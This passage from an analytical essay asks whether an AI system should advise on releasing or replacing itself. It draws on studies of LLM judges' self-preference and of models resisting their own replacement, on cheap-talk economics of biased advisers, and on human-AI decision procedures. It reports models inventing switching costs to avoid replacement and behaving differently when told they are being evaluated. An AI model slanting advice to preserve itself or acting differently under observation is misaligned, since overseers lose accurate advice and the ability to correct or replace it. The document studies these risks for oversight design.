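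This is direct evidence for treating closely related models as part of the system concerned, though the effect is modest. Answer order was a bigger problem in the same experiment. When Awuni and colleagues swapped which answer came first, the judges reversed their choice in 55% of pairs. A company worried about bias in a model judge should probably address answer order before bias related to model family.

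Telling an AI judge that it wrote something can also change the score it gives. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then score one another's sets out of 7. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. But labeling a set "your own selection" instead of crediting it to another language model raised its score by 0.43 points on average. Scores rose for all ten judges, whether or not the label was true.

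In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores. Ansari and colleagues found that labelling answers with the product names of the models that wrote them made self-preference slightly weaker, but their labels did not explicitly state that an answer was the judge's own. An assistant that knows it is summarising tests of its own successor may be closer to the situation Chae and colleagues created.

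### Models that judge their own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to deciding which model to keep than grading medical answers is. They asked 23 models about 1,000 invented software upgrades. Each scenario gave test scores for a system in use and for a proposed replacement that scored up to five percentage points higher on average. Each model considered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement.

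A reasonable adviser might recommend keeping the old system if the improvement is too small to justify switching. But the advice should be the same whichever system the adviser plays. Migliarini and colleagues therefore counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system but replacing it when it played the replacement. This measure doesn't require deciding which recommendation was right.

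Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A model that answered at random would score 25%, so the lower rates mean little by themselves. But random answers would produce just as many reversals against the model's assigned interest, which Migliarini and colleagues report were extremely rare.

The bias was greatest when the two systems had similar scores. When models played the system in use, they cited switching costs or operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned. When they played the replacement, they dismissed the same costs and described the same small improvement as a critical advantage. More reasoning generally reduced the bias. The rate for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 70% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38% at its highest.

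Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models whether one outside system should replace another, with the models playing neither system. The models tended to keep the old system when the improvement was small and to choose the new one when it was larger. They gave similar advice when cast as the replacement, but the most biased models gave different advice when cast as the system in use. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from resisting replacement rather than from favoring the new system when cast as it.

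Six models took a harder version of the test, in which the system in use was as capable as its replacement but more likely to produce malicious or vulnerable code. They still showed the bias in 31% to 78% of scenarios. The rate was lower than in the ordinary test for three models, including gpt-oss-20b, and higher for the other three.

The results closest to the release example come from a version that used real product names and published test scores. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the system in use, it accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time. It accepted replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Migliarini and colleagues judged Claude's scores to be stronger than its own. If the earlier version in the example behaved like this, the executives should expect its recommendation to lean towards release, a bias they would miss if they only checked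 whether the model favoured staying in use.

### Are these results artefacts of the tests?

These scenarios are contrived. The models had to choose based on a handful of scores, whereas real advisers would have months of records to consult and colleagues who might challenge them. The version with real products partly addresses this objection, because the favouritism did not depend on invented scores. But the decisions were still hypothetical, and none of these experiments observed a model drafting advice on an actual release.

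Another objection is that the models are role-playing. Their training text includes many stories in which a machine resists being switched off, and a prompt that opens with "you are the system facing replacement" could lead a model to continue such a story. The comparison with neutral advice does not rule this out. Stories about machines resisting replacement are much more common than stories about software campaigning to be installed, so role-play would also produce bias mainly when the model is cast as the system in use. Migliarini and colleagues note a similar dispute over an experiment in which agents resisted shutdown. Critics attributed the resistance to conflicting instructions.

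The cause of the slant matters less to someone taking the advice than it seems, because a recommendation that imitates a character in a novel is as slanted as one with any other origin. But knowing the cause helps predict when the slant will appear. If the slant comes from role-play, an assistant whose instructions never mention its own future might show very little of it, and rewriting the instructions might be an easy fix.

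The wording of the prompt affects the results. Migliarini and colleagues assembled their scenarios from 23 opening prompts, 29 ways of presenting the scores and 55 closing questions, so no single phrase can explain the overall pattern. But one Qwen model's rate of 77% fell to 68% when the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old model, and to 32% when the prompt told it to accept replacement. It rose to 81% when the prompt mentioned a competitor. These shifts are a good reason not to treat any of the rates as a fixed property of a model. An employee who writes the prompt for a real decision could also shift the advice considerably without knowing it.

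Models may also behave better when they detect a test, in which case the published rates would be too low. When Migliarini and colleagues told a reasoning version of the same Qwen model that it was in an evaluation, its rate fell from 33% to 20%. The evidence is weak, since the model's rate without this message had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs.

The hardest objection to answer against a general claim about AI systems is that models differ widely. GPT-5.1 scored 20%, while its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 61%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost no bias by this measure, but in the test with real products it agreed to be replaced by nearly every challenger, including models with lower scores. Such readiness to be replaced is still a bad quality in an adviser, but it is not self-preservation. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have overcorrected.

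The evidence shows that many models' advice changes with the role a prompt gives them, and that this effect can change from one version to the next. It does not support the claim that AI systems in general protect themselves.

### What each claim justifies

The structural claim supports a standing rule, perhaps based on elmerdata's list of sensitive decisions, that no model may vote or advise on its own family. The rule would not need a new experiment for each version, which is useful when one version's results are such a poor guide to the next. It would also cover a model that defers too readily.

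The structural claim relies on an incomplete analogy with human conflicts of interest. The claim is probably still strong enough to justify forms of exclusion that take little effort, such as deleting a system's recommendation. It is a weak basis for having people gather the evidence themselves, because it does not establish the size or direction of the bias and so does not show that the extra work is worthwhile.

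The behavioural evidence is more useful for deciding where to spend that labour. In the better-controlled grading experiments, the bias ranges from zero to a little over 20 points and is usually larger in more capable models. In the replacement experiments it is often much larger, especially when the decision is close. If a new model fails its safety tests badly, a biased summary is unlikely to hide the failure. If it falls just short of the required standard, the company has good reason to pay for people, or at least a model from another developer, to examine the evidence.

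A company could also measure its own assistant's bias before relying on it, by giving it the same test records twice and changing only which model it is told it is. If the recommendation changes, the executives have a specific reason to give it less weight. A recommendation that stays the same is less informative, because a model that approves every replacement would also give the same answer both times.

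## When is advice from an interested party worth having?

Suppose the executives run that test and find that their assistant's recommendation is biased towards release. They could ignore the recommendation, or they could use it after allowing for the bias. Patients often make this kind of allowance when a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation recommends knee surgery, because the surgeon still knows more about knees than they do. Economists have a theory of how much information biased advice can convey. Much depends on whether the listener knows how biased the adviser is.

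### Why precise advice becomes vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a fact that the decider does not. The adviser sends a message, and the decider then acts in a way that affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and the decider cannot verify it.

In the release example, suppose the executives must decide how many customers get the new model in its first month. As far as they can tell, the right number is equally likely to be anything from zero to a million. The earlier version ran the tests and has the exact number, but its advice is aimed at getting them to choose a figure 50,000 higher.

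In millions, the right number *x* is between 0 and 1, and the bias *b* is 0.05. The executives' loss is the square of the gap between the number they choose and *x*. The adviser's loss is the square of the gap between that number and *x* + *b*.

If the executives believed every figure, the earlier version would do best to report 350,000 when the right number was 300,000. The executives would anticipate this and subtract 50,000. But if the earlier version expected the subtraction, it would add 100,000, the executives would subtract 100,000, and the adjustments would keep growing.

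Making advice vaguer can remove the adviser's reason to exaggerate. Suppose the earlier version can only report "low", "middle" or "high", and the executives respond with 67,000, 300,000 or 733,000 customers. If the right number is 200,000, its target is 250,000. Reporting "middle" leads to a number 50,000 above that target, while reporting "high" would overshoot it by 483,000.

For this to work everywhere, the boundaries between categories must fall where the adviser is indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. The executives respond to each category with its midpoint, so at a boundary *x*ᵢ the adviser's target must lie halfway between two midpoints:

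(*x*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ)/2 + (*x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₊₁)/2 = 2(*x*ᵢ + *b*)

Rearranging this shows that each category is 4*b* wider than the one below it. With *N* categories, the lowest has width (1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*)/*N*. That width must be positive, so *N* must satisfy 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three. The categories run from 0 to 133,000, from 133,000 to 467,000, and from 467,000 to a million. The last is the widest, so the advice is vaguest when the adviser recommends a large release, which is when the executives would most like detail.

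Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, a paper with funding from Britain's financial regulator, sets out the expected loss for this version of the theory:

expected loss = 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

This loss is about 0.016 in the example, which corresponds to a typical error (the square root of the loss) of about 126,000 customers. Without any advice, the executives would choose 500,000 and expect a loss of 1/12, or 0.083, and a typical error of about 289,000. At best, then, advice from a mildly biased adviser removes about four fifths of the loss. There is always another stable outcome in which the adviser's messages contain no information and the executives ignore them.

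Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two categories are too many, and advice carries no information.

### Letting the adviser decide

If the executives let the earlier version set the number, it would choose 50,000 too many every time. The loss would be *b*², or 0.0025, which is less than a sixth of the loss from consulting it.

| Bias | Most categories possible | Loss from consulting the adviser | Loss if the adviser decides |
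|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Ottaviani credits the economist Wouter Dessein with proving more generally that delegation beats consultation if the bias is small enough. Delegation leads to a small, constant error but uses everything the adviser knows, whereas consultation loses information because only vague advice is credible. With these numbers, delegation beats consultation whenever advice carries any information, and it beats deciding alone until the bias reaches about 0.289.

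This challenges both the case for excluding a system from decisions about itself and the usual picture of careful human approval. Executives who approved every recommendation unread would get the same outcome as if they had delegated the decisions, and in this case they would do better than colleagues who read each recommendation sceptically.

One reply is that the earlier version wrote the tests, so it chose what to find out as well as what to report. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied experts who choose what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns whatever identifies their own preferred action. If the expert only advises, they know that the listener will discount advice based on such information. In some problems this gives the expert a reason to learn things that are equally useful to both sides, and asking for their advice is then better than letting them decide.

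Passing the advice through an intermediary can also help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the information, which can make the junior more honest, and for some levels of conflict the minister does better this way than by delegating the decision.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) showed that even unreliable messages can be useful. It describes an earlier example in which two people cannot communicate through reliable messages but can through a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. A missing pigeon might never have set out or might have got lost, so the recipient learns less from its absence. But at a bias of 0.05, even the ideal amount of noise would reduce the executives' loss only from 0.0159 to 0.0158, which is too little to justify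 making the company's communication less reliable.

### When the bias is uncertain

So far the executives have known the bias exactly. Suppose instead that it is 0.05 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. An adviser with a bias of 1 would choose a million customers too many, for a loss of 1. The expected loss from delegation is now:

0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.102

This is worse than the 0.083 from ignoring the adviser and choosing 500,000. Delegating and deciding alone do equally well when the probability of the extreme bias is about 8%.

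An extremely biased adviser does much less damage under consultation than under delegation. An adviser with a bias of 1 always reports "high", so executives who know the odds discount that report and respond to it with about 677,000 customers instead of 733,000. Solving the same boundary equations with this extra adviser gives an expected loss of about 0.029. Consultation becomes better than delegation once the probability of the extreme bias exceeds about 1.6%.

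| Arrangement | Loss if the bias is certainly 0.05 | Loss with a 10% chance that it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives decide alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Executives consult the adviser | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Adviser decides freely | 0.0025 | 0.102 |
| Adviser decides, up to 760,000 customers | 0.006 | 0.021 |

The last row is a form of limited delegation. Ottaviani shows that when the executives know the bias, the best limit lets the adviser choose any number up to 1 − *b*, here 950,000. That limit helps very little. When the bias is uncertain, a lower limit leaves the executives worse off if the adviser is mildly biased but prevents the worst outcomes if the adviser is strongly biased. The lower limit does better than consultation in both columns. A company could similarly let a deployment agent widen access gradually, up to a ceiling that people set without its advice.

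These comparisons depend on how extreme the worse bias is. If that bias were 0.5 instead of 1, free delegation would give an expected squared error of about 0.027, slightly less than consultation. The case against delegation therefore depends on a small chance of a very biased adviser, which counts heavily because the errors are squared.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) examines a starker version of the problem, in which the designer of an AI adviser doesn't know whether it wants to help or hurt them. A hostile adviser has to keep its reports plausible to avoid detection. The paper studies how the designer can limit the damage by controlling the system's information and freedom to act, rather than how to identify a hostile adviser through tests. This supports a middle course, in which people may use a system's advice but keep the range of possible outcomes narrow.

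Trust in a system for one kind of decision also may not extend to another. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) distinguishes delegating a particular decision from being willing to delegate any decision. Being willing to delegate any decision requires near-perfect alignment if the system's values differ from the person's. Even if their values are the same, it requires the person to defer completely to the system's beliefs. A company could reasonably let the earlier version choose between bug fixes and still refuse to let it decide whether to release its successor.

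### Evidence that the executives can check

Advice is worth much more if it comes with evidence. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advisers who supply verifiable information, which means they can withhold a test record but not fake one.

Unsupported advice from an adviser with a bias of 1 would be worthless. But suppose the adviser holds a record that proves the right number, and the executives know that it does. If they would choose 500,000 when the adviser stayed silent, the adviser would show them any record that proved a higher number. The executives would therefore infer from silence that the right number was below 500,000, and choose 250,000. But then the adviser would also show any record that proved a number above 250,000. The same reasoning repeats until the executives treat silence as proof that the right number is zero, and the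 adviser discloses everything.

This improves on cheap talk because a large bias no longer matters if the executives know its direction. Milgrom and Roberts find that a single interested party can be enough to bring out all the relevant information, provided the decider is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the party's preferences.

The executives in the release example may not meet those conditions. If the test code never checked for some kind of failure, the earlier version has no record of it to withhold, so its silence doesn't show that it is hiding something. To draw conclusions from a gap, the executives would need their own list of the tests that should exist. They would also need to know which way the assistant is biased, which is hard to assume because different models were biased in different directions in the replacement experiments. An audit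 must also be able to expose a false record, because otherwise the evidence is just more cheap talk.

Some evidence of their own would help the executives, but it could also change the advice they receive. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) modeled a decision-maker who has an imperfect but unbiased signal of the truth, and found that this signal could make an expert's advice less informative. A company that ran a few small tests of its own might therefore gain less than it expected if it still relied on unsupported advice from the system. This is a reason to make independent tests good enough to rely on without the system's advice, or to use them to check specific claims.

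### Why copies are not rivals

Courts let interested parties argue partly because their opponents can answer. Milgrom and Roberts cast some doubt on the general idea that competition brings out the truth. If the decider is unsophisticated or poorly informed, hearing from several interested parties is not usually enough to bring it out, since they may all prefer to withhold the same thing. Competition helps such a decider when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If one adviser wants a larger release and the other a smaller one, the other would probably like to show any record that the first would rather hide.

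Two copies of the earlier version don't meet this condition. They have the same training and target, so they would send the same message and withhold the same records, and even ten copies that agreed would be no more reassuring than one. Closely related models are only a little better, given the evidence that AI judges favour answers from models in their own family.

A company could instruct one copy of an AI system to argue against release. This might produce useful objections, especially if the copy can cite test records that the executives can check. But that copy would still have the same training and knowledge as the other. If training has left both unable to recognise a particular failure, neither will bring it up.

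A model from a competing developer is a more plausible rival. In the replacement experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor much more readily than replacement by Claude, so a Claude model and a Gemini model might be biased in opposite directions about which product to keep. They could share a bias on other questions, for example if both had learned from similar text to treat a certain kind of risk as unimportant. Having two suppliers doesn't guarantee opposition, so the company would have to check for it on the particular decision.

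### Do AI advisers behave as the theory predicts?

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) ran the Sobel and Crawford game with eight language models as advisers. Each model received a number between 0 and 1, a bias and the payoff rule, and sent one message. The researchers logged 39,569 calls, with biases ranging from 0 to 0.12. They excluded Llama 3.3 70B from the combined results because too many of its messages broke the format rules.

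The other models typically reported the true number plus their bias, rather than a vague category. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports came within 0.002 of that sum. The researchers also scored messages from 0 to 1 on how much of the available information about the true number they carried. At a bias of 0.12, the theory allows a score of at most 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

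If the adviser always adds the same amount, the listener can subtract it and recover the truth. But this pattern also matches a less comforting case in Ottaviani's theory, in which the adviser cannot tell sophisticated listeners from naive ones who follow recommendations literally. If a fraction *q* of listeners are naive, the adviser reports *x* + *b*/*q*. Sophisticated listeners correct for this, but naive ones are worse off. If every listener is naive, the report is *x* + *b*, which is what the models sent. The models may simply have used the most obvious strategy, but adding *b* is also the best strategy for an adviser who expects everyone to believe the report.

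Some of the models could play more strategically. When the prompt included the number of categories the theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct category in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The models without extended reasoning never exceeded 0.5%. Newer models therefore seem to have the ability but not to use it unprompted. A company should be cautious about assuming that later models won't use it unprompted either.

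The listener in the experiment was a statistical procedure that used cases in which the true number was known to learn how to interpret each message. The executives in the release example have no such cases. The prompt also gave the models their bias as a number. A bias from training would not be stated this way and might vary from one question to the next, so there would be no constant amount to subtract.

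Advisers that learn from feedback may behave differently again. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses an adviser that uses reinforcement learning to adjust its messages, repeating whatever has brought it more reward, while the decider always responds in the best way. The adviser learns to be informative when the two want the same thing. When they don't, its behaviour keeps cycling, and during those cycles its advice is highly informative and payoffs are higher than in any stable outcome of the original theory.

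That result is more encouraging for deciders than the 1982 one, but it is theoretical and assumes that the decider notices when the adviser's words change in meaning. A decider who meets the adviser thousands of times might notice, but executives who approve a few releases a year would have little chance to.

### What the theory leaves out

Under squared error, releasing to 100,000 customers too many is exactly as bad as releasing to 100,000 too few. But a company can often correct an overly cautious release the next month, while it may be unable to undo serious harm. If overshooting is ten times as bad as falling short by the same amount, the largest bias at which delegation still beats deciding alone drops from about 0.289 to about 0.139. Even this understates the problem, because the theory covers a single decision and leaves out the value of waiting for more information. A company that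 can reverse its mistakes can also use them to learn how far to trust the adviser.

The theory also leaves out persuasion. Its deciders draw the correct inference from every message, so a well-argued recommendation has the same effect as a single word. Real executives might accept a good argument when they ought to discount it. They would then be delegating unintentionally, with no ceiling on what the adviser could choose. The strength of this effect is an empirical question. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people rated AI advisers more convincing than human ones but did not change their donations.

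The hardest omission to repair is a bias that nobody can measure. The best arrangement depends on the chance of an extreme bias, and the 10% figure was invented. People may also guess the bias badly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who assume that an AI system chooses much as humans do, or that it shares their own preferences. Both assumptions make them more willing to delegate, whether or not delegation is warranted.

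Testing could replace the guess, but it would take many tests. Suppose an extreme bias appears independently in some fraction of decisions, and the company wants 95% confidence that the fraction is below 1.6%, the point at which delegation stops beating consultation. It would need about 186 test decisions without a single extreme recommendation, or about 36 for the 8% threshold. The tests would have to resemble real release decisions closely enough that the system behaved the same way in both. The bias can also change between versions, so the company might have to repeat the tests for each new one.

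## Do people decide better with machine advice or without it?

On average, people decide better with machine advice than without it, so keeping an AI system out of a decision usually reduces accuracy. In one experiment, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes. Those working alone were right 55% of the time, and those who saw an AI system's answers were right 69% of the time. The AI system alone was right 73% of the time, so people who overrode it tended to make their answers less accurate.

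*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It reported differences between average scores as a fraction of the typical spread of individual scores (Hedges' *g*). People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers and risk scores. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored on average 0.35 standard deviations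 lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

AI agents found and read the papers for the newer analysis and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different family audit more papers. They warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than those in the 2024 analysis, but the overall pattern is the same in both.

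The right comparison depends on the available alternatives. A hospital could in principle let software sort scans without a doctor, so it should worry that its doctors might be making the results worse. A company that has ruled out letting a model approve its own release is choosing between people deciding with the model's advice and people deciding without it. For that company, 0.53 is the better guide to what it loses by excluding the model's advice, although the experiments mostly involve systems with no stake in the answer.

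### When overriding the machine helps

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but when the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46. In a test on bird images, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

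*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people predicted more accurately with an algorithm's recommendations but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm that advised them. Both the stronger and weaker judges used information beyond the recommendation. The stronger judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances, while the weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct.

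*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes college advisers who, by talking to students, learn things an algorithm has no access to. It also cites evidence that judges in Kentucky overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so discretion can add prejudice as well as knowledge. Some people working with a machine do better than either they or the machine would alone. In the stock-ordering experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), the estimated bounds on the share of people who did so ranged from 30% to 61% across versions of the task.

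Executives deciding on a release may have information the model lacks, such as how a major customer plans to use it. It is hard to tell whether their judgment is better than the model's, because a company makes few such decisions and may not discover a mistake for months.

That lack of feedback may also make the model's advice less useful. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, they performed 0.31 worse than the better of the person and the machine alone. With both, they performed about 0.3 better, but this estimate rests on 24 comparisons and is compatible with no gain. None of the experiments deliberately varied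 feedback, so other differences between them could be responsible. Executives who read a fluent explanation but rarely learn how their decision turned out are closer to the group that received explanations without feedback.

### Accepting wrong answers

Average gains also reveal little about what happens when the advice is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

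People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident (77%) than the people working alone (65%), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. The concept is close to automation bias but emphasizes people who never form their own answer. A person who delegates a calculation and checks the result hasn't surrendered in this sense.

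Payment and feedback helped people reject wrong advice, but not enough to match their accuracy without the assistant. In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without these incentives. But participants with the incentives still solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% without the assistant. A 30-second limit made regular users of the assistant even less accurate when it was wrong.

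Even on these results, a reliable assistant would raise average accuracy in both groups if people used it in the same way whatever its reliability. It would have to be right more than about 36% of the time in the first experiment, and more than about 53% of the time for the people with money and feedback, who did better alone. The danger for a release decision is that the assistant's errors may all be of the same kind. An assistant that is usually right but always wrong about unsafe models would raise the executives' average accuracy while making them less accurate about unsafe models, the cases that matter most.

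The puzzles took minutes, but an office may use an assistant for months and find it right nearly every time. People are then likely to check its work less, and there is little reason to expect the checks they still make to cover the worst errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

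Incentives can make overseers try harder, but catching errors also depends on whether the errors are detectable, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).

### Can an AI system argue people out of their judgement?

An executive who has reached a view may still change it after discussing it with the system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again.

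The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind it.

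When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote about 294 words a message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was inaccurate.

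In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Maier and colleagues found no change in donations. The results may differ because the AI in this experiment had instructions to persuade.

The experts in these experiments were trying to persuade members of the public, so the results don't show that an AI system could change the minds of executives on a subject they know well. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, but it was still 5.4 points. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though a release vote could easily take place before the effect fades.

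A company can apply the limit that worked in the experiment. If a system's case for release has to fit on one page, with each claim tied to a test record, the system can't persuade executives by the sheer amount it writes. The executives can read the page after recording their own views, without talking to the system.

### Judging separately

An organisation can use an AI system's judgement without showing it to the first person who decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also working without the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

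Suppose people are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| First person | AI | Share of cases | Share that end correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Right | Wrong | 11.25% | 8.44% |
| Wrong | Right | 21.25% | 15.94% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% | 0% |

In the two middle rows, the second person is right three quarters of the time, so the procedure is right in about 88% of cases, more often than either the person or the AI alone. It needs the second person only when the first two judgements differ, which happens in 32.5% of cases.

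Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements about deepfake videos. They paired answers that people had given without AI advice and calculated what the procedure would have decided. It was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

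The procedure also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and did clearly worse in three. All three involved hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. A second person who does little better than chance cannot resolve much, so the procedure suits tasks that people can do reasonably well themselves.

Most of the advantage of using an independent second person came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who received the AI's advice directly adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person reached the same answer as the AI 71% of the time.

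When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, people who received advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. This seems to contradict Shaw and Nave, whose participants followed about 80% of the wrong answers they asked for. One likely reason for the difference is that in some of the datasets, including those on deepfakes and criminal rearrest, people gave an answer before they saw the AI's. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the assistant before they had thought about the puzzle. Committing to an answer first probably protects people from bad advice but also makes them less willing to accept good advice.

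The hybrid confirmation tree performs poorly when the AI is wrong. In those cases, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, and the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than ordinary advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working without AI. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

That 47% is also well below what independent errors would produce. Cases that mislead an AI system often mislead people too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that, on a range of forecasting tests, current models' errors don't naturally differ enough from people's to guarantee a gain, and that changing the prompt had limited success. A company should therefore treat the 88% as optimistic even for an AI with no stake in the result.

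### When the system always votes for its own release

Now suppose the company uses the same procedure to decide on releases, and the earlier version votes to release every new model in its family. If 85% of those models are safe, its vote is right 85% of the time, the same as the AI in the first example. The procedure's overall accuracy also stays at 88%.

The errors are distributed differently, however. Because the earlier version automatically votes for release, a model is blocked only if both people object. The first person votes to block 75% of unsafe models, and the second person supports the block in 75% of those cases. The procedure therefore blocks 56% of unsafe models (0.75 × 0.75), whereas one person deciding alone would block 75%.

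A company could reverse this by removing the system's vote and letting either of two people block a release. An unsafe model then gets through only if both people are wrong, so the company blocks 94% of unsafe models. But the company releases a safe model only if both people are right, which happens 56% of the time.

| Who decides | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models released | Unsafe releases per 100 candidates, if 15 are unsafe |
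|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 75% | 75% | 3.8 |
| A person and an AI that is equally good at judging safe and unsafe models, with a second person for ties | 88% | 88% | 1.8 |
| A person and an AI that always votes for release, with a second person for ties | 56% | 94% | 6.6 |
| Two people, with a third for ties | 84% | 84% | 2.3 |
| Two people, either of whom can block | 94% | 56% | 0.9 |

Replacing an unbiased AI with another person lowers accuracy from 88% to 84% and raises the average number of people per decision from 1.3 to 2.4. This is the downside of excluding an AI unnecessarily, and it is small for a handful of releases a year.

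An AI can do harm even if it sometimes votes against release. By the same arithmetic, the procedure blocks fewer unsafe models than one person would if the AI catches fewer than half of them. This threshold doesn't depend on how accurate the people are, as long as they are equally accurate and all errors are independent. To be as useful as another person, the AI must catch 75% of unsafe models. The company cannot use the AI's overall accuracy to check whether it meets either standard, because most candidates are safe. It would need the AI's record on unsafe models, of which there may be very few.

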